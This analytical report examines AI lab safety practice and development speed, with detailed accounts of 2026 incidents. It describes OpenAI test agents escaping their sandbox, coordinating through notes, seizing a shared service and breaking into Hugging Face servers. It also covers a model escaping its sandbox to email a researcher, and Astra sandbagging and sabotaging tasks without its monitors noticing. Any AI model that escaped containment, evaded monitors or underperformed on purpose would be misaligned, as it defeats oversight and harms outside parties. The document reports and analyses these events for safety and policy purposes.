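Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth. They reason that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, while a short delay matters little if the benefits will be enormous whenever they arrive. However, they model a household that lives forever, so delay only postpones its benefits, whereas Bostrom considers people who may die before they receive any. Anyone choosing between the two conclusions has to decide how much that loss matters.

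Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by pushing development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or by becoming permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead for extra precautions, though he notes that leads currently last only a few months. His basic model assumes the danger from AI comes at launch. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so pausing between finishing a system and launching it would need much better containment than OpenAI had that summer.

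### Release teaches what testing cannot

Developers can't anticipate everything people will do with a product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. It behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to have them. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

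If only real use reveals a harm, delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, turns this into a model with two periods. An invented case shows how it works:

- If everyone uses a technology, it brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each period.
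- If only some people use it, the benefit and the harm shrink in proportion.
- If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who use it.
- When adoption is reversible, people stop using a technology they know to be harmful. When it is irreversible, those who started in the first period are stuck with it.

| First period | Total value if reversible | Total value if irreversible |
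|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Release to two thirds of people | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Hold back, with laboratory tests that find the harm half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold back and learn nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If people can stop using the technology after its release, releasing it to everyone is clearly the best of the four options. If they can't, holding it back for testing is best, provided the tests would detect the harm more than about 44% of the time.

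Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slower adoption largely because they assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years to appear on average, after which half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. They acknowledge that early use in a few sectors might teach society more, which would be a reason to experiment.

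They also show that companies adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong places first, when they bear only part of the harm. For example, a social media company might profit from a use of AI that damages democracy. So even if early release is good for society as a whole, a developer that profits from it is poorly placed to judge how early it should happen.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not catastrophes. A laboratory probably couldn't measure AI's effects on schools or employment, but testers can learn a good deal about a model's own behaviour. Longer test conversations would probably have exposed the Bing chatbot's problem. According to Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat*, Claude Mythos escaped from its sandbox in a test and emailed a researcher before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to the model.

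Anthropic then gave Mythos to roughly 50 vetted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly recommends running small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Anthropic could withdraw access at any time, whereas DeepSeek could learn from the people who downloaded v3.2 but couldn't take the model back.

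### If careful developers stop, careless ones will lead

Some developers who worry about AI argue that they should keep building it because, if they stopped, the most powerful models would belong to whoever cared least about safety. Governments and executives make the same argument about countries. According to *Against racing to AGI*, both Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

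Working at the frontier may also make safety research more useful. Results from a weak model may not hold for a stronger one, and a strong model can do some of the research itself. OpenAI once based its alignment plan on building an automated researcher as capable as a human. Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves little also supports moving fast.

But every developer in the race can reason this way. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of disaster is 10% if it leads and 20% if its rival does. If it stays out, the rival leads and the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls to 15%. But joining also gives the rival a reason to hurry. If that raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the careful developer has made the world less safe. With these numbers, joining helps only if it raises the two risks by less than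 a third.

The rival may also believe that it is the careful one and reason the same way, in which case both will race, though they can't both be right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa infer from his account that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. A developer's confidence in its own caution is therefore weak evidence that its presence makes the race safer. Better evidence would be a precaution that it took to its own disadvantage and that its rivals then copied.

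In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what racers believe, including that AGI could come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They argue that racing would still be a mistake. Winning is worth little to a developer that can't control what it has built, and rushing makes losing control more likely. The prospect of domination also gives the side that is behind a reason to start a war before the leader finishes. Misuse or a gradual loss of human control could also come long after the first AGI is built.

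They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think nobody faces such an opponent yet. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

Most of this concerns governments, which can negotiate treaties and inspect each other's data centres. A company has fewer ways to influence its competitors, so the frontier argument is more persuasive for a company acting alone than for a country. It supports staying close enough to the frontier to study the strongest models, which does not require being first or copying the least careful rival.

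### Society can protect itself

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers should provide most of the protection against misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the developer has to let the model help both or neither. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud later, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly guard against biological weapons by controlling the materials and equipment needed to make them.

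They call this approach resilience, and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. If only a few companies control it, one flaw in a popular model can expose everyone who relies on that model, and defenders may lose access to tools that attackers build for themselves. Resilience would include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and, more controversially, the open release of models.

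Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to have time to adapt, because they think AI will spread slowly even if the models themselves improve quickly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers, and they expect AI to be delayed for similar reasons. On this view, the speed of development matters much less than how people use the results.

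In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept most of this position, but they expect capabilities to keep improving fast. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which they call the most neglected part. They don't tell developers to hurry, though, and they acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time.

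The most damaging reply comes from the same camp, in a 2026 essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* concedes that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes and that markets are bad at pricing rare disasters. In 2019 an international report estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them, even after Covid. When society hasn't funded a protection it should have, a developer can't reasonably use that as grounds for omitting its own safeguards.

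Resilience also takes time to build. At the pace Veracode measured, a three-month head start over attackers would let organisations fix about 23% of their software flaws. Attackers can use a new model without waiting for factories and offices to reorganise. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave defenders such a head start, so a developer's restraint can help society become resilient.

The break-ins of 2026 raise a further problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from deployment, and they expect a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and nobody had trusted them with access to that company's systems. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which fits the resilience argument. A better sandbox at OpenAI might also have stopped them, and only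 OpenAI knew the test was taking place.

The argument is also weaker for AI that acts less like a tool. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and others (2025) agree that AI works mostly as a normal tool before any strong AGI appears, which leaves open what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to support such releases cautiously and be ready to change course, but a change of course would come too late for models already released.

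### From speed in general to a particular default

An argument for fast progress does not automatically justify every risky practice a fast developer adopts. Before August 2026, OpenAI let a model using tools run unmonitored in some internal jobs. To defend that default on Bostrom's grounds, someone would have to show that monitoring delays life-saving technology, and by how much. On his basic numbers, a month's delay gives each person about a 0.2% chance of dying before the launch. Monitoring that caused such a delay would be worth it for people alive today if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, or by less if the risk was already high. Many safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask before it spends a customer's money, would not delay a cure at all.

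The argument from learning counts against unmonitored jobs, because a developer that isn't watching learns little from what its model does. To rely on the frontier argument, OpenAI would need evidence that it would lose its place near the front if it used computing power for monitoring, and that it would use that place to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a short delay does a lab very little harm. To rely on the resilience argument, OpenAI would have to show that the companies its models might attack already had defences good enough to stop them, which Hugging Face did not have.

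Some permissive defaults could pass these tests. A developer might let a few hundred volunteers run an agent without approving each action, on accounts where they can reverse anything it does. Monitors would record the agent's mistakes, and a named manager would review the results after a month. The volunteers would accept the risk knowingly, and the developer would learn things that laboratory testing might not reveal. The same setting would be much harder to defend for millions of customers whose agents can send emails to strangers.

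## What developers spend, promise and do

Budgets and internal schedules would show most directly whether developers put capability work first, but almost all of them are private. Outsiders have to infer this from job titles, published promises, the few reviews that developers allow, accounts from former employees, and cases where a developer held back a model it could have sold.

### Safety staff

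In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) reported an estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. None of the companies would supply its own figures. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, made the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, from aligning and securing models to protecting users' mental health.

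The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounty programs, so some of the 373 may do little safety work. It probably also missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 safety staff, objected that all its key teams did safety work.

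The objection has some force, because the result depends heavily on who is counted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time technical safety researchers and OpenAI had 15. An engineer who spends a third of the week teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests might appear in one count but not another.

Still, safety staff are a small minority unless the count is very far off. If Glass.ai found only one in three of them, the true share would be about 10%. The 11,000 also include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, who don't do capability work. If only 4,000 of them worked on building models, the 373 would be about 9% of that group. Comparing safety researchers with capability researchers would be much more useful, but the companies have not published the numbers needed to do it.

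Small teams can also achieve a lot. Olson notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company with about 4,000 employees. And headcounts go out of date quickly. The column appeared in March 2026, and if 119 was right for Anthropic then, the staff transfers the company was making in November would more than double it.

### Computing power

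In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Later accounts often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a much larger promise. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

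The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI fell short, because there is no public record of how much computing power the team received. But Leike was one of the two people in charge of using it, so his complaint is hard to dismiss.

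There is no current figure for the share of computing power that any frontier developer devotes to safety. The nearest is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work it covers, which resembles the 2023 promise only by coincidence. If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's chips, the monitors would need a further 6%. That 6% would exclude alignment research and safety testing, whose computing use OpenAI doesn't report.

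A developer also shows its priorities by what it does first when it can't do everything. In August 2026, when many research jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments, OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. This is the company's own account of one queue over a few weeks, but it describes safety jobs going ahead of capability jobs when the two were competing directly for the same scarce resource.

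### Promises that changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their published safety frameworks in ways that make their caution depend more on what competitors do.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required depend on how dangerous the model is | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic will pause if its models' capabilities outrun its safeguards | Anthropic will publish its plans and risk assessments, and recommend rules for the whole industry |

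OpenAI's new clause lets it lower a requirement only after it confirms that a rival has released such a system, announces the change publicly, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

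That is true of some kinds of misuse, but the last condition lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose they stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more careful than the rival. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent this, and it would be making that judgement while losing customers to the rival.

Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also mentions this pledge. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus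 Anthropic*, the company has since said that "you can't do safety from second place".

The new policy provides for a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap. It also lets senior leaders and the board veto big advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it. Anthropic has already made changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

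A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, so dropping it may have been more honest than keeping it. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. But employees, customers and governments may have relied on the pledge when deciding how far to trust the company. It is now harder for them to predict what it will do when caution would hurt its business.

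### Grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, grades developers on their policies and conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, research and news reports, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gives grades from a year earlier.

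| | Summer 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The 2026 reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, but the overall grades of the top three companies did not fall. The grades are a poor guide to whether developers are becoming more careful, because an average over six categories can stay level while one gets worse, and reviewers may apply different standards from one edition to the next.

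They also partly measure openness. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed in 2026, had not answered the survey. The reviewers would see little difference between a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing and one that does no testing. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of downloadable models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

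Several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were already very worried about advanced AI. Another panel might have given higher marks, particularly for existential safety, the industry's weakest category, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable systems. The weakened pause commitments are stronger evidence than the grades because readers can check them without sharing the reviewers' views.

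### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen much more than the institute's reviewers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that AI research by the company's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

It reached a similar verdict in October on a different danger, that a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that this risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked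 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and safeguards have to improve fast enough to replace it. How fast they must improve depends on the speed of capability work. METR tried to measure that speed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff.

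METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, safety researchers who would once have had a year before models reached a certain level have just over six months, or between about four and eight months across the confidence interval.

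METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's overall progress had not sped up nearly that much, so staff may have overestimated their gains, or the gains may apply to tasks that were not holding research back.

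Anthropic chose to have its acceleration measured, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is about safety, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

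The public version of Anthropic's August report also made the acceleration look smaller than the private version did. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

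A factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

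In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that these reviews don't restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but thought six people could not audit a frontier developer.

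METR's published findings do not suggest that it is lenient with the companies. It criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and, according to its list of its work, found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's lack of authority seems the more serious problem. It can tell the public that a safety case is inadequate, but Anthropic decides whether to proceed.

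### Dissent at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

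Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR's team work from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denied it.

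OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it did not say what else the researchers had done. The two accounts disagree mainly about motive. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone, or managers may have used a rule they normally ignored to remove critics. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because OpenAI has not published the rule, the messages, or what happened to other employees who shared similar material.

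Whatever OpenAI's motive for the firings, other employees now have a reason to tell METR less. In a letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules that let researchers speak freely to auditors would be better evidence that it does.

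David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time. According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough and had a culture problem. Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI prepared its releases, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, since satisfied employees have little reason to make a public statement.

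Concern about the pace of AI development probably extends well beyond the companies' safety teams. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. That is nearly four times as many people as Glass.ai counted in safety jobs. Wang guessed that the signers were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. On that estimate, about nine in ten employees did not sign, though some of them may have agreed with the petition and feared for their jobs.

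### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved security partners. The model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used it to exploit those flaws. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos*, no developer had initially withheld a finished model from all public use since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

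A developer might exaggerate a model's danger to make it sound impressive. Mowshowitz acknowledges relying on Anthropic's word, but argues that a bluff would soon have failed, because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many bugs and large technology and security companies were working with the model. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss to protect outsiders, though nobody outside the company knows how large the loss was.

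A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use its strongest systems itself. METR found that Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that internal models like these accounted for much of its faster progress. A limited release reduces the danger that criminals will misuse a model, but it doesn't reduce the dangers of internal use, and capability work can continue at full speed.

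Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of the company's critics, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, have argued over how to weigh such decisions. Calvin listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop the pause commitment. Amodei replied with choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, accepts that these losses were substantial. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still devote most of its resources to capability.

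### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of whether a safety framework can slow a developer down. Under the framework, a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

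| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
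| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI's statements do not support the claim that a dangerous test result prompted the pause. The framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, had more to do with the restrictions on Astra work that began on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after only a few days of tests. It imposed the restrictions while it was still unsure of the model's rating.

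So a voluntary promise changed OpenAI's behavior before Astra had harmed anyone. But the framework lets the company decide when it has done enough. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model 27 days after the first announcement. It had not given a release date before then, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

The word "sufficiently" leaves much to judgement, because the framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable failure rate. In published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other defences, including programs that detect misuse and stricter limits for suspicious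 accounts, so the real risk should be lower.

OpenAI also knew that one of its defences was becoming less reliable. When it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide its behaviour, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. That supports the claim that Astra was safer in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to hide, because the count includes only behaviour the monitors caught.

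OpenAI does not always put capability ahead of safety. It launched Astra, its best model, with restrictions that it expected to annoy paying customers. It warned them that checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and it initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

In November OpenAI released two more models with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had at first paused work on Astra because of a Critical rating, but within about three months it had released three models with that rating.

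## Whether incidents change the default

OpenAI restricted Astra before the model harmed anyone. The company's July 2026 hacking tests are a harder case, because staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the models being tested broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI changed a lot afterwards. Whether this is a new default depends on how much the company already knew, how quickly it acted, whether other developers followed, and whether the changes lasted.

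### Warnings from May to July

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
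| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this and some of the note-passing |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, using a rebuilt service |
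| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

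The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

People inside OpenAI therefore knew about the weakness. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how much the agents were communicating, although another team had noticed some of it nearly six weeks earlier. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the on-call staff had worked out that agents were passing notes and using the shared service to move through the network, and still advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this episode among several warnings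 that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision could be an early case of the normalization of deviance, though a single decision by on-call staff is not enough to establish that.

OpenAI took the July outage more seriously. It removed the login details that the agents had shared, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Then it restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI fixed particular flaws but kept the unsafe default of running capable hacking agents without a monitor reading their reasoning.

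Its own alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

### Protections that customers already had

OpenAI had better safeguards than the ones it used in these tests. Its public products came with instructions for the model to stay within bounds, filters that block dangerous requests, and a second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI used neither these safeguards nor its monitors for other internal work in the tests where the break-in happened. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards during the test.

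A developer that wants to measure the most a model can do has a good reason to turn off some safeguards, because it will learn little if a filter refuses every hacking task. But this reason doesn't apply to monitors that only watch and raise an alarm, because they don't limit what the model can do. OpenAI could have kept its monitors running without distorting the measurement.

OpenAI later estimated how much its existing safeguards would have helped. In preliminary tests, agents working on ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the same reduction had applied to the attack, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. Those seven might have achieved nothing, since the agents depended on each other's discoveries.

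OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had improved the monitors by studying what these agents did. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

### What OpenAI made mandatory

OpenAI paused its riskiest research work as soon as it had identified the problem. By the end of August, about five weeks later, it had introduced these requirements:

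- Monitors must read a model's reasoning and actions whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For Astra, this applies to all use of tools.
- High-risk code must run inside isolated virtual machines, with two separate layers of controls on what it can reach over a network.
- High-risk work may not reach the live internet, either directly or through another system.
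- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the 30-minute rule for pausing the activity applies.

The 30-minute rule reverses the decision of 27 June, because staff are now expected to stop a test unless they can show that the alarm is false.

OpenAI changed its training as well. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some earlier training had also rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI never intended. The company is now extending training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

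Other parts of the response were still plans in August. OpenAI was building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answered an alert, and it was still writing rules on which teams must respond and who may approve a restart.

It is uncertain how much of this resulted from the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent (Fortune, 2026). Astra's possible Critical rating accounts for some of it, including the extra monitoring for that model. But OpenAI had the monitors before July and had not used them on these tests, so the break-in is the most likely reason it extended them so widely within weeks.

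Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the incident probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes the delay to OpenAI's research and whatever Hugging Face spent on repairs.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood read about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post about the same investigation, lists what it excluded:

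- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate
- whether its planned remedies would work.

The investigation also did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training or their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they took no payment.

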